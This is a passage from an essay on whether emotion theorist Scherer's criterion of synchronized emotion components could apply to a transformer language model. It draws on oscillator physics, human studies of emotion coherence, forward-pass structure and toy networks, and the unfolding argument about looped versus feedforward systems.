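|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
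| One-way fixed link from x to y | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mutual coupling | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The second column is the same in every row because a high pulse is equally good evidence of a high voice in all three cases. The other two columns distinguish the cases. With a shared cause, raising the pulse directly leaves the voice at its average, because it doesn't change the news. With a one-way link, the voice follows the pulse but not vice versa. With mutual coupling, each follows the other.

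Testing both directions matters because if the experimenter changed only the pulse and the voice followed, the link could still be either one-way or mutual. That result would show that one component drives another, as the driven reading of Scherer's criterion requires, but not that the components change each other, as the mutual reading requires.

The intervention has to change one quantity without affecting the other by a separate route, which is hard to arrange in people. A drug that speeds up the heart might also tighten the throat, making the drug a new shared cause of changes in pulse and voice. Frightening someone is an even worse test, because a fright is the kind of ordinary event that changes both together. The task is easier in neural networks, because researchers can edit activations directly. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in one direction when they used steering on Claude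 Sonnet 4.5, changing an internal pattern to affect behaviour.

The intervention test shows which way influence runs, but not whether the influenced system has any behaviour of its own. Moving a pendulum moves its shadow, and changing a radio signal changes the clock that follows it, while neither the shadow nor the clock affects its source, so the test gives the same result for both. Telling them apart requires cutting the connection to see whether the second system carries on, or widening the mismatch to see whether the agreement eventually fails. A shadow has no speed of its own to change, but a clock that is made to run much too fast will lose its lock on a weak signal.

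### How far the physics binds psychology

A psychologist who calls a frightened father's reaction synchronized can't mean exactly what Huygens observed. The father's heartbeat and breathing are self-sustained rhythms, but his judgement that his daughter is in danger and his half-rise from the chair have no natural frequency. Most of the changes in Scherer's model happen once per event. Such changes have no phase difference, so the textbook's conditions about frequencies don't apply to them.

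Physicists have themselves broadened the meaning of "synchronization". *The synchronization of chaotic systems* (Boccaletti, Kurths and colleagues, 2002) applies the term to chaotic systems that adjust "a given property of their motion" to a common behaviour through coupling or forcing. The property needn't be a frequency. Some of these systems move in discrete steps, so computing layer by layer wouldn't by itself disqualify a network.

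In the stretched sense, the coupling need not even be weak. Pikovsky and Rosenblum describe complete synchronization, in which two identical chaotic systems have exactly the same state at every moment. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow at a characteristic rate. Coupling that pulls each system towards the other counteracts this growth, and if the coupling strength is more than half the growth rate, the difference disappears. The systems then agree as perfectly as a pendulum and its shadow. But without the coupling, each would still move chaotically, and the two would soon diverge. So physicists exclude rigid joints because the joined parts have no separate behaviour for the connection to bring into agreement, not because the agreement is too close.

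Physicists also use the word "synchronization" for some cases where systems share a cause but don't interact. Pikovsky and Rosenblum report that two nearly identical oscillators with no connection to each other can synchronize if the same random noise acts on both, because each one's timing comes to follow the pattern of the noise. The textbook definition refers to interaction, so it doesn't obviously cover this case. The oscillators would still run without the noise. In the phone-call example, by contrast, the formula for the pulse only adds the seriousness of the news to some unrelated noise, and doesn't describe how the pulse would behave over time if left alone.

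Psychologists are free to use the word differently, and Scherer's definition of emotion doesn't depend on physics, but the physics is still useful for testing arguments that appeal to it. In the theory of oscillators, synchronization doesn't require influence in both directions, as the radio-controlled clock shows, so the theory doesn't support the argument that appraisal and expression can be synchronized only if expression acts back on appraisal. The physicists' treatment of rigid joints also counts against the argument that a fixed link is the best possible synchronization because it never fails, if psychologists want to keep the part of the concept that concerns independent systems. They may have good reason to, since Scherer also assumes that the subsystems work independently much of the time.

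Sander and colleagues' proposal draws more on the physics of synchronization. They attribute a rise in coupling to appraisal, which would be like raising K from 0.5 to 2 in the two-oscillator equation. The proposal predicts a threshold below which the components influence each other without synchronizing, and that intervening on any one component would change the others.

When the three arrangements are applied to Scherer's model, appraisal has two roles. The father's appraisal is a shared cause of changes in his heart and face, and it also has a one-way link to his face. If appraisal were the only thing connecting his heart and face, their correlation would vanish across episodes in which he appraised events in exactly the same way. On the driven reading this wouldn't count against synchronization, because appraisal would still be coordinating components that can vary separately. In Sander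 and colleagues' version some correlation should remain, since action tendencies also activate the body and the face.

Of the conditions for synchronization in physics, the requirement that the parts can vary independently applies most directly to emotion, and this independence can be measured in people. The more often a person's voice or pulse departs from their appraisal, the more independence an emotion has to overcome.

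## How closely emotion components move together in people

Psychologists use "coherence" to mean how closely measures of different emotion components vary together. The degree of coherence in people affects how many human reactions the synchronization criterion rules out. If a person's face and pulse always matched their judgement, the criterion would rule out none, and if they hardly ever matched, it would rule out most of what people call emotion.

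Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005), in *The tie that binds*, measured feeling, facial behaviour and bodily response together in 59 women students in the United States as they watched a film with an amusing scene, a sad scene and another amusing scene. Each woman turned a dial from moment to moment to show how amused or sad she felt. Trained coders used a dial to rate how amused or sad she looked, and sensors recorded her heart, circulation and skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. On average, the correlation between how the women felt and how they looked was 0.73 for amusement and 0.74 for sadness. Amusement had a correlation of 0.51 with skin conductance and only 0.22 with the heart and circulation.

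Turning a dial might disturb the emotion being recorded, so the researchers compared these women with participants who had no dial. They found little or no difference in the two groups' expressions and bodily responses.

### From two recordings to one number

Researchers can calculate coherence between people or within one person, and the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose Ann rates her amusement at three moments of a film as 6, 7 and 8, and coders rate her smile as 1, 2 and 3. Ben's amusement is 2, 3 and 4, and his smile is 5, 6 and 7. At every moment, the more amused person smiles less, so comparing the two suggests that amusement suppresses smiling. Yet each of them smiles more when they are more amused, and the correlation within each person is 1.

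Scherer's definition concerns changes within one person's episode, so the within-person figure is the relevant one. Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) recommend it for a similar reason in *Coherence of emotional response systems*. Older studies often compared people with one another, and the correlations they found between feeling and behaviour range from slightly negative to strongly positive.

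Some responses are slower than others; blood pressure, for example, reacts more slowly than the face. Researchers therefore usually shift one recording against the other by up to ten seconds in either direction, in one-second steps, and take the largest of the 21 correlations as the person's coherence for that pair of measures. In a 2023 study by Zerwas and colleagues, widening the window from one second to ten raised the average correlation between feeling and behaviour from 0.41 to 0.47, so most of the agreement appeared without long delays.

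Two unrelated recordings will usually match fairly well at some delay by chance, so the largest of 21 correlations is rarely close to zero. Some studies also discard the sign, because a strong feeling may go with a faster heartbeat in one person and a slower one in another. The average across people must then be positive even if nobody's components are connected.

In their 2024 review, Mauss and colleagues suggest a remedy, which is to pair one participant's feelings with another participant's pulse and measure the coherence between them. Strangers who watch the same film laugh at the same jokes, so their recordings will agree to some extent. If one person's own feelings and pulse agree more than that, the extra agreement must come from something within the person. The test may be too strict for Scherer's purposes, though. Two people who appraise a joke in the same way should react in similar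 ways, so the test would discard agreement that is partly due to appraisal.

A single correlation for a whole film also doesn't show when the components began to move together. For example, a viewer's pulse might average 70 and their smile score 0 during a dull first half, then 90 and 5 during a funny second half. If the pulse varies by about 5 and the smile score by about 1 within each half, with no relation between them, the correlation over the whole film is still about 0.83, entirely because both averages rose between the halves.

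Researchers can look for a change in the relation itself by calculating the correlation in a short window, moving the window along the recording, and marking where the correlation departs from its usual level. In the example, the correlation would be zero in any window inside one half. On the driven reading, the joint jump is already a coordinated change, provided that appraisal caused it. The jump is not enough for Sander and colleagues' proposal of rising coupling, which predicts that the moment-to-moment variations will also start to track each other.

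Such methods are still developing. *Switching component models for capturing emotional response patterning and synchronization processes*, a research project's summary, lists what they must determine: whether an average or a relation has changed, when it changed, which components took part, and how people differ. The project planned to combine two existing techniques, one that detects shifts between distinct states of a system and one that finds groups of measures that vary together.

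### Films and conversations

In their review, Mauss and colleagues found only nine studies that measured coherence within people second by second, during a changing situation, with at least 50 participants. Six of them give a fair idea of the range of results.

| Participants and situation | Feeling with expression | Feeling with bodily response |
|---|---|---|
| 59 women students, film with amusing and sad scenes (2005) | 0.73 for amusement, 0.74 for sadness | Skin conductance: 0.51 for amusement, −0.39 for sadness. Heart and circulation: 0.22 and 0.00 |
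| 125 students, amusing film (2011) | 0.68 | Not measured |
| 186 women students, talking to a stranger about a distressing film (2014) | 0.12 with positive expression, −0.13 with negative | Between 0.07 and 0.13 in size |
| 60 younger and 60 older adults, sad film (2018) | 0.43 | 0.43 with the time between heartbeats |
| 63 adults, four films (2020) | Not measured | 0.37 with a combined measure |
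| 100 to 117 women, film with amusing and sad scenes (2023) | 0.47 | 0.40 with skin conductance, −0.05 with the time between heartbeats |

The 2018 and 2020 figures for bodily responses and the 2018 figure for expression are absolute values, which makes the components seem to move together more closely. The other figures keep their signs. The 2014 figure for negative expression is negative, as expected, because the dial ran from negative to positive feeling.

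In most of these studies, feeling agreed more closely with expression than with the body. The same film format produced figures of 0.74 in 2005 and 0.47 in 2023, in groups that differed in age. The lowest figures come from the conversation, the situation most like ordinary life. Those averages include participants whom the researchers had told to hide or rethink their emotions, so they probably understate the agreement when people talk freely. But speakers also use their faces for purposes other than showing what they feel, so the figures may be low even in free conversation.

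The averages also hide large differences between people. For the 2011 film, individual correlations between amusement and behaviour ran from −0.36 to 0.92. People at the bottom of that range tended to look less amused when they felt more amused. Mauss, Shallcross and colleagues (2011) argue in *Don't Hide Your Happiness! Positive Emotion Dissociation, Social Connectedness, and Psychological Functioning* that a smile the person doesn't feel may get in the way of social connection. Participants whose behaviour followed their amusement more closely had fewer depressive symptoms six months later, with a correlation of −0.25. This link is modest, but random error in the recordings would not be expected to predict later health.

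The average correlation of zero between sadness and the heart in the 2005 study is harder to interpret. Individual correlations had a standard deviation of 0.46, so many participants had sizeable ones, some positive and some negative. Their hearts may really have responded to sadness in opposite ways, but choosing the largest of 21 chance correlations for each person would also scatter the results on both sides of zero.

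### Faces that do not follow

Studies that use films depend on continuous ratings of a few emotions, mainly amusement and sadness. In a larger body of experiments, researchers have examined whether people who have an emotion show it on their face. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) reviewed these experiments in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* to test Paul Ekman's theory that each basic emotion has its own facial expression.

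Emotion components move together most closely in amusement, with average within-person correlations between 0.56 and 0.73. Every participant gave a full smile, with raised cheeks, when an experimenter clowned, but only 23% did in response to single jokes. For other pleasant emotions, such as enjoying a picture, the correlations were mostly below 0.4. For sadness, the correlation was 0.24 when people imagined sad scenes, compared with 0.74 in the 2005 film study.

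The limited evidence on fear points to low coherence. In one experiment, none of the people who watched a frightening film showed the complete expression that Ekman's theory predicts, and only 18% showed any part of it. Among people with a strong phobia of spiders, a third showed some part of it when they approached a spider. In a study of anger, researchers had a child cheat schoolchildren out of a prize, and an average of 4% of the schoolchildren looked angry.

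Researchers have tested surprise more carefully than other emotions. *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues, 2006) reports eight experiments in which an event contradicted participants' expectations. Most participants said they were surprised, and their behaviour confirmed it. Only 4% to 25% showed it on their faces, usually just by raising their eyebrows. Nobody produced the full display of raised brows, wide eyes and open mouth. Making the surprise stronger or changing how social the situation was didn't alter the result.

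In their 2013 review, Reisenzein and colleagues conclude that neither weak emotions nor people hiding their emotions seems able to account for the gap.

These findings are stronger evidence against Ekman's theory than against Scherer's. Scherer's component process model doesn't assign each emotion one fixed facial expression, because the expression depends on the results of many separate appraisal checks. When a surprised person goes still and stares, the components of their emotion may be well coordinated even though their face doesn't match the textbook expression. But an uncoordinated reaction can also leave the face still, and researchers could only tell the two apart by also recording the person's appraisal.

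### Appraisal and the order of checks

Nearly all coherence studies leave out appraisal. They measure feeling, behaviour and the body, which correspond to three of Scherer's five components. For a language model the relevant pair is appraisal and expression, so even the best human figures are for a different but related pair.

*Emotion Coherence*, part of a psychology textbook, summarizes a 2004 study in which George Bonanno and Dacher Keltner compared the faces of people telling stories with the themes of what they were saying at the time. Sad expressions appeared when people talked about loss, and angry ones when they talked about injustice. Full smiles also appeared during talk of injustice, rather than during talk of happiness or pride, where one would expect them. For sadness and anger, the participants whose faces matched their themes most closely also reported the strongest emotion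 at the end. The themes are only an indirect sign of appraisal, because someone can describe a loss that they no longer appraise as one.

Brain recordings measure appraisal more directly and can time it. In two experiments, Grandjean and colleagues recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes while participants looked at photographs. The first experiment varied whether a picture was new and whether it mattered for the participant's task. A pattern of activity linked to novelty appeared about 90 milliseconds after the picture, and a pattern linked to task relevance appeared about 50 milliseconds later. The second experiment varied how pleasant the pictures were and whether they helped the participant towards a goal. Pleasantness affected the signal first. Helping or hindering a goal affected fast brain rhythms at around 600 milliseconds, late enough for Grandjean and colleagues to attribute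 the effect to conscious, controlled processing.

The component process model predicts this order for those four checks. The evidence doesn't cover the checks on coping and norms. The times mark when the scalp signal began to differ between kinds of picture, and a check may have reached preliminary closure at a different time. The brain might begin to assess relevance much earlier, in a form that scalp electrodes can't detect.

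The order doesn't establish dependence either. Two processes that start together but run at different speeds would finish one after the other even if neither needed the other's result. The timing of brain signals also doesn't show whether a finished check goes on to affect the face or the heart. Even if it does, a one-way chain from novelty to relevance to expression would produce the same sequence, so the recordings don't favour mutual influence over one-way influence.

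Grandjean and colleagues also describe a first attempt to examine how feeling arises. The study compared participants' brain rhythms when pictures gave them a conscious feeling and when they didn't. Two bands of fast rhythms differed, one of them mainly towards the front of the head. The study compared only brain rhythms, so it didn't test whether the emotion components themselves changed together.

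### What makes the components agree

Psychologists disagree about why the components of emotion move together at all. In their 2024 review, Mauss and colleagues follow the psychologist James Coan in dividing the theories into two families, and they use his example of a bear charging at someone.

On the latent view, the bear activates fear, and fear causes the racing heart, the flight and the feeling of terror. The fear is called "latent" because researchers infer it from its effects instead of observing it directly. The review puts Scherer in this family, with appraisal as the central mechanism. In its simplest form, the view predicts that coherence rises with the intensity of the emotion, is equally strong between every pair of components, and is the same in all people and situations.

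The studies give little support to the simple view that emotion components all move together. In a 2005 study, women with greater coherence felt more intense amusement, but there was no such link for sadness, and a 2018 study found no effect of peak intensity on coherence. In a 2023 study, feeling agreed well with skin conductance but hardly at all with heart activity. Among the 63 adults in a 2010 study, feeling and heart rhythm agreed most in people trained in meditation, less in dancers, and least in people with neither kind of training.

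However, unequal correlations don't refute a common cause. The heart also responds to breathing and posture, and the face to conversation. Even if appraisal affected both equally, the one more affected by other influences would follow it less closely. Ekman expected large individual differences, and the more careful latent theories allow for them.

In the emergent view, no central cause produces the components of an emotion. A charging bear poses several problems at once, so the person runs to get away, their heart supplies the muscles with blood, and their brain marks the event as one to remember. Afterwards the person experiences all of this as fear. The components make up the emotion much as savings, a house and a car make up someone's wealth, and a person can be wealthy without the three rising and falling together. Coan concludes that the view requires no covariation among the components.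 If they occur together in front of the bear, that's because the situation requires all of them. At the zoo, the same person might feel something they call fear without a racing heart or any urge to run.

James Russell, another theorist in this family, thinks observers add to the impression of coherence. He argues that the components combine in many different ways, and that people use the word "fear" only for combinations that happen to resemble their idea of a typical case.

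Another possibility is that the components form a network, each acting on the others. Batja Mesquita wrote in 2003 that they "tend to influence, but not fully determine, each other", and that each also has causes of its own. This is close to the mutual reading of Scherer's criterion, with no single mechanism controlling the components.

The conversation study offers a rough version of the intervention test for mutual influence. It instructed some participants to suppress their emotions, and their feelings then agreed less with both their expressions and their heart rhythms. If hiding an expression weakens the link between feeling and heart rhythm, the components may well influence one another. But hiding an emotion takes effort, which affects the heart directly, so the instruction may have changed expression and heart rhythm separately. The 2018 film study gave some participants a similar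 instruction and found no difference in coherence.

As in the example of pulse and voice, correlations alone can't settle the dispute. Mauss and colleagues accept this for the two families they compare. They hold that components cohere loosely, to a degree that depends on the person and the situation, and that finding coherence doesn't show that emotions have a central cause. So the human evidence can show how closely components agree, but not that people satisfy the mutual reading, or even that appraisal coordinates the components.

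### How much coherence the criterion can ask for

Emotion components in people cohere only loosely, so some episodes can fail the synchronization criterion. People can feel more amused than they look, or report surprise while their faces don't move. Scherer's claim that the subsystems often work independently is correct, at least for the ones researchers have measured. When those subsystems do agree in a particular episode, they could have failed to.

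Requiring an emotion to include a matching facial expression would exclude too much. At least three quarters of the participants in each surprise experiment would not count as surprised, though most of them said they were. Scherer's very high synchronization rating for everyday emotions is also hard to reconcile with a film audience in which nobody showed a complete fear expression and most showed no part of one.

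He has a partial defence in the words "all or most". A frightened viewer with a blank face might still have four of the five components: an appraisal of danger, a pounding heart, an urge to look away and a feeling of fear. This can't be checked against the existing studies, because they leave out appraisal and action tendency. The defence works less well for the conversation, where feeling was only weakly related to the face and to the body.

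Scherer could also reply that weakly coordinated reactions aren't full emotions. But that would mean telling many people who report surprise or irritation that they are mistaken, based on a threshold he has never stated.

The other option is a low threshold, which needs a baseline. A correlation of 0.13 means little without knowing how closely the same person's feelings, facial expressions and pulse agree when little is happening. The 2024 review recommends comparisons with neutral states, less intense emotions, and conditions such as hunger, tiredness and mental effort. A truly neutral state is hard to produce because neutral films tend to be boring, and boredom is unpleasant.

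## What happens, and in what order, in one forward pass

Psychologists have to infer from recordings whether a person's face depends on their judgement, and the recordings usually leave several answers open. Engineers know exactly how a language model is wired, so they can work out which of its numbers can affect which others before recording anything. This gives the order of events in a forward pass and rules out some kinds of influence. Whether a possible influence actually occurs depends on the weights.

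### The order of the computation

Claude Sonnet 4.5, like most current language models, is a transformer, a network whose layers use attention and a residual stream. Its forward pass can be pictured as a grid in which each column is a token, in reading order, and each row is a layer, with the first at the bottom. Each cell holds the residual stream for that token after that layer.

Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. They read the residual streams of the current token and all earlier tokens as the previous layer left them. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which attention heads and feed-forward steps can pass information to other layers or other tokens. Information can therefore move to later layers and later tokens, but not to earlier ones.

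Suppose the model that received the painkiller message has 60 layers. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their emotion readings about two-thirds of the way through the network, which would be layer 40. The "terrified" reading at the colon in layer 40 can affect the colon's stream in layers 41 to 60, and through them the probabilities for the first word of the reply. It can't affect layer 39, and it can't affect the dose token's stream in any layer, because that token comes earlier in the text. The dose token's stream in layer 10 can affect the colon's stream from layer 11 upwards.

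The representation comes before the output, and the output can't affect it within the same pass, because the network computes the probabilities from the stream after the last layer and no other step uses them. Attention heads in the same layer can't affect each other either, because they all read the stream as the previous layer left it. If one head in layer 30 adds to the fear pattern while another favours "I'm concerned", any agreement between them comes from a shared cause earlier in the pass.

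In the next pass, the first word of the reply adds a new column on the right of the grid, and the old columns stay as they were. The new word can influence a fresh assessment at its own position and at later ones, but it can't revise the assessment at the colon that led to it. By contrast, when the father hears his own voice shake, it changes the judgement he already holds.

Whether the representation and the output are simultaneous depends on how one counts time. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) separates layer time, which advances with each layer of a pass, from generation time, which advances with each new token. In layer time, the fear reading at the colon in the example comes twenty layers before the probabilities for the first word. In generation time, both belong to the same step, because one step contains a whole run through the layers. Similarly,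 an observer who checked on the father once a minute would find the judgement and the tense face in the same minute, even if the face followed by half a second.

Appraisal and expression computed in one forward pass are simultaneous only if time is measured in tokens. This doesn't rule out synchronization, which allows for delays between components.

### A network small enough to work through by hand

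Coming earlier gives the representation a chance to affect the output, but doesn't show that it does. The other possibilities are easiest to see in a very small network. Its input s is +1 for a dangerous dose and −1 for a safe one. An appraisal unit copies the input, so h = s. The output combines two routes:

$$o = v h + u s$$

A positive o stands for worried wording, a negative o for cheerful wording, and zero for no expression. The weight v sets how strongly the appraisal unit acts on the output, and the weight u sets how strongly the input acts on the output through a route that bypasses the appraisal unit.

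The last column of the table shows the intervention test. The dose is dangerous, so s stays at +1, but an experimenter sets h to −1, its value for a safe dose.

| v | u | Output for a dangerous dose | How h and o relate in ordinary use | Output when someone sets h to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Always agree | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Always agree | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Always agree | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | No expression | −2 |
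| 1 | −2 | −1 | Always opposed | −3 |

Because h equals s in ordinary use, the output is (v + u) times s, which depends on the weights only through their sum. The top three networks therefore behave identically, with the same perfect agreement between appraisal and expression. Yet in the network with weights 0 and 1, deleting the appraisal unit would not change any output. Appraisal and expression agree in that network only because the dose causes both.

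With weights 1 and −1, the other route exactly cancels the appraisal unit's effect on the output, so the network assesses danger but expresses nothing. With weights 1 and −2, it gives a cheerful answer to every dangerous dose. Steering experiments on this last network could mislead. Raising h always raises o, so steering the appraisal unit would push expression in the matching direction, even though appraisal and expression always disagree in ordinary use. The results differ because steering measures only the route through h, while ordinary output reflects the sum of all routes.

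In this architecture, every input determines both h and o, but whether they agree depends on the weights learned in training. If training scores only the output and rewards worried answers to dangerous doses, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 does equally well. The trained output could therefore depend entirely on the appraisal unit, half on it, or not at all.

Trained networks do differ inside in this way. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to track whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of some units with those from another input and checked whether the answer switched to the correct one for that input. This is the test in the last column of the table, applied to groups of units. The smallest group that made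 the answer switch more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

They found the same in six language models that share the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at working out from a sentence who receives something. GPT-2 small relied on three attention heads to do this, while the other five, which differ from one another only in the random starting point of their training, relied on two each. With a stricter threshold of 95%, some of those five needed two heads and others three. These tasks have nothing to do with emotion, but they show that models can produce equally good answers through different internal mechanisms.

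In a real transformer, the most literal counterpart of the bypass u is the direct path from a token's starting vector to the output, which skips every layer. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), this path moves no information between tokens and mainly captures which words tend to follow which. So it couldn't carry information about the dose to the colon. A bypass in the painkiller case would have to consist of attention heads that do this without using the "terrified" direction.

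Part of the counterpart of v is visible in the weights. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the model's final conversion into word scores directly to emotion directions, skipping the layers in between. The "afraid" direction raised the scores of "panic" and "terror" and lowered the score of "enthusiasm". The skipped layers can strengthen or cancel this effect, though. The *Primer* cites a 2023 study in which Dao and colleagues found attention heads in a small transformer that cancel the output of a head in the first layer.

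### Change without a previous state

Scherer's definition requires changes in the states of the components, and a change requires an earlier state. The father's pulse was at some rate before the call, and the news raised it. A forward pass has no such earlier state, because the network computes every activation afresh from the text. "Change" could still mean a difference between inputs, between tokens or between layers.

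Sofroniew and colleagues compared inputs with different painkiller doses. The lower and higher "terrified" values came from separate passes, so nothing in the network moved from one value to the other. The comparison is like one between two identical fathers, one whose daughter has swallowed sixteen tablets and one whose daughter has swallowed two. It shows what difference the dose makes, which is what a causal claim needs, so it can support the driven reading's requirement that appraisal cause the response. But it doesn't describe an episode, in which one individual moves from one state to another.

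A comparison between tokens is closer to the father's experience, because text has an order and each token can add new information. The fear reading and the probabilities for the next word both have values at every token of the message, so one could plot the two series and look for moments when both jump. But while the model processes the user's message, its probabilities are predictions of the user's next word. They become the model's own expression only at the colon. The pass that ends there gives only one set of probabilities for the reply, so a series requires later passes.

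A very simple network can also produce a joint jump across tokens. If the small network with weights 0 and 1 received the inputs −1, −1 and +1 in turn, h and o would both jump at the third input. On the co-occurrence reading, they would have changed together, even though the network carries no information from one input to the next and its appraisal unit has no effect on its output.

Only comparing layers reveals an earlier and a later state within a single pass. The residual stream at the colon after layer 40 is the stream after layer 39 plus what layer 40 added. If the fear reading were near zero at layer 10 and high at layer 40, that would be a change in a state the network passed through.

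The output exists only at the end of the pass, so it can't be directly compared with the fear reading at each layer. Researchers can work around this with the logit lens, which applies the final conversion to the stream at an earlier layer to produce a provisional prediction. They could then plot the fear reading and the provisional prediction through the layers. But the network doesn't use the provisional predictions, and both curves are readings of the same stream. The "afraid" direction directly raises the score for "panic", so a layer that adds to that direction will raise both curves at once. Agreement between the curves would therefore partly reflect the measuring method.

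### Layers as time

Treating layers as moments in time is an established practice in mathematics. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, and this rule has the same form as the simplest way of calculating a moving object's path, which is to repeatedly add a small step in the direction of travel to its current position.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, extend the idea to whole texts. They treat each token as a particle, its stream as the particle's position, and attention as the force between particles. To make proofs possible, they leave out the feed-forward steps, replace the learned attention weights with the simplest possible ones, and keep every particle on the surface of a sphere. In this heavily simplified model, the particles attract each other and quickly gather into a few clusters, which then merge much more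 slowly into one.

The researchers also tested a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, on a paragraph from Wikipedia. The token vectors became more alike from layer to layer up to the 24th and last layer, and more alike still when the researchers extended the model to 48 layers.

If each particle moves on a circle and attends equally to all the others, the equations become those of the Kuramoto model, a standard account of how large groups of oscillators synchronize. With only two oscillators, the model reduces to p′ = d − K sin p, which describes how one oscillator's lead over the other changes. In the transformer case, d is zero because no particle has a natural speed of its own. Any lead other than exactly half a cycle then shrinks until the two coincide. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) reports that proofs of clustering on the circle now also cover many cases of unequal attention.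 *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (2026) lists extensions to transformers with feed-forward layers and to causal attention, in which tokens attend only to earlier text.

Synchronization therefore does occur in the mathematics of transformers, but it occurs between tokens. If the tokens clustered, the streams of "8", "mg" and the colon would become alike. Appraisal and expression correspond to two features of a single token's position, which are how far the colon's stream extends in the "terrified" direction and which words it favours. All the tokens could gather in one place while these two features disagreed, as the features do in the small network with weights 1 and −2. The simplified model also lets every token act on every other, whereas in a language model earlier tokens act on later ones and not the reverse, much as a broadcast signal acts on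 a radio-controlled clock.

Farid adds two cautions about treating layers as steps in time. A pass has between 6 and about 100 layers, so results about long-run behavior apply only in adapted form. Each layer also has its own weights, so the law of motion changes at every step. *Time consciousness* raises a more basic doubt when it discusses feedforward copies of looped networks. It argues that extra layers add to a system's spatial layout but don't add moments, since both kinds of system receive an input at one time and give an output at a later one.

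A transformer's forward pass has a real order of events, because each layer needs the previous layer's result. But the whole message is there at the start, so no new input arrives between layers. The father's reaction can change course if his daughter tells him partway through that she has vomited up the tablets, but nothing like that can happen within a single pass. The pass also ends after the last layer whether or not the assessment has settled, whereas Scherer's checks send commands only once their results are firm enough.

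ALBERT is an exception to the point about weights. All its layers share the same weights, so its forward pass is a loop that applies one rule 24 times.

### A loop and its copies

To see what such rewriting preserves, let a be the strength of an appraisal of danger and e the strength of its expression, and let each act on the other. At each step the new values, marked with a prime, are

$$a' = 1 + 0.5e, \qquad e' = 0.5a$$

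Each new appraisal, a, is 1 for the news itself plus half the previous expression, e, as if hearing his voice shake made the father judge the danger to be greater. Each new expression is half the previous appraisal. Both start at zero and approach a = 4/3 and e = 2/3, the only values that further updates leave unchanged. Without the feedback from expression, the appraisal would stay at 1, so the feedback raises it by a third.

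The last two columns show what happens if someone sets e to 0 at step 3, as if the father forced his voice to be calm for a moment.

| Step | a | e | a with the disturbance | e with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 (set by hand) |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 1.313 | 0.625 | 1.313 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.313 | 0.656 | 1.25 | 0.656 |

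The disturbance lowers the appraisal at step 4, the expression at step 5 and the appraisal again at step 6, and each drop is half the size of the one before. By the intervention test, appraisal and expression influence each other.

Unrolling turns this loop into a feedforward network. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) describes a network with one layer for each step the loop would run and the same weights in every layer. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unrolling a loop with n memory units that runs for t steps adds (t − 1) × n units. Here the loop has two units and runs for six steps, so unrolling adds ten units, for a total of twelve.

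The stack produces exactly the numbers in the table, including those in the disturbed columns. Setting e to 0 in layer 3 lowers the appraisal to 1 in layer 4.

For news of any strength s, a third network computes a = 1.313s and e = 0.656s in one step, matching the loop's output after six steps. But it has no intermediate step to disturb, and setting e to 0 leaves a unchanged. In this network, appraisal and expression share a cause but don't affect each other.

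The loop and the stack still differ. The loop has one expression unit, so holding it at zero lowers the appraisal to 1 for as long as it is held. In the stack, someone would have to hold a separate unit in each layer to get the same effect. The loop can also run for a seventh step, while the stack ends at the sixth layer. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) treats such pairs as computationally equivalent but built differently, with the looped version using less energy and taking up less memory in a computer or fewer neurons in a brain.

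Whether appraisal and expression influence each other in the stack depends on what counts as the same component. An appraisal unit acts on the expression unit in layer 3, which then acts on a different appraisal unit in layer 4. If "appraisal" names a particular set of units, the influence runs one way, but if it names a function that a different unit performs in each layer, the influence is mutual. The second view fits Scherer's model better because he defines the components by their functions. On that view, a network without loops could meet even a requirement of mutual influence, and Scherer's call for a dynamic architecture wouldn't exclude it merely for lacking loops.

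This doesn't mean that language models satisfy it. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) reports a proof by Liao and Poggio that networks with a residual stream are equivalent to looped ones when certain weights are identical across layers. Most transformers have different weights in each layer, so nothing in their design makes them unrolled loops, though training could produce something similar. To show that it had, researchers would need to find an internal representation of the coming expression in the middle layers, alter it, and see the appraisal-like representation change in later layers. Altering the final probabilities wouldn't work, because nothing in the pass follows them. Within a single pass, the appraisal-like representation can influence the actual expressive output, but the output can't influence the representation.

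### The unfolding argument

Consciousness researchers have long disagreed about how much it matters whether a network has loops. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a particular pattern of influence among a system's parts, measured by a quantity called φ (phi), which is zero for every feedforward network. On recurrent processing theory, consciousness requires signals to return from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Under both theories, a network without loops has no experience, however it behaves.

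Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that no evidence could support such theories. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which rest on what people report.
2. For any looped system, some feedforward system gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can tell such a pair apart, unless it measures their internal workings.
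4. Measurements of brain activity can't serve as the initial sign of consciousness, because the link between the two is what researchers want to find out.

If proponents of these theories accept that the feedforward twin is conscious, the theories are false. If they deny it, no possible evidence could support them, which puts the theories outside science. Doerig and colleagues illustrate this with a surgeon who replaces the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends on the same signals. The patient would still describe the sound of rain as before, but the theories imply that the patient would no longer consciously hear it.

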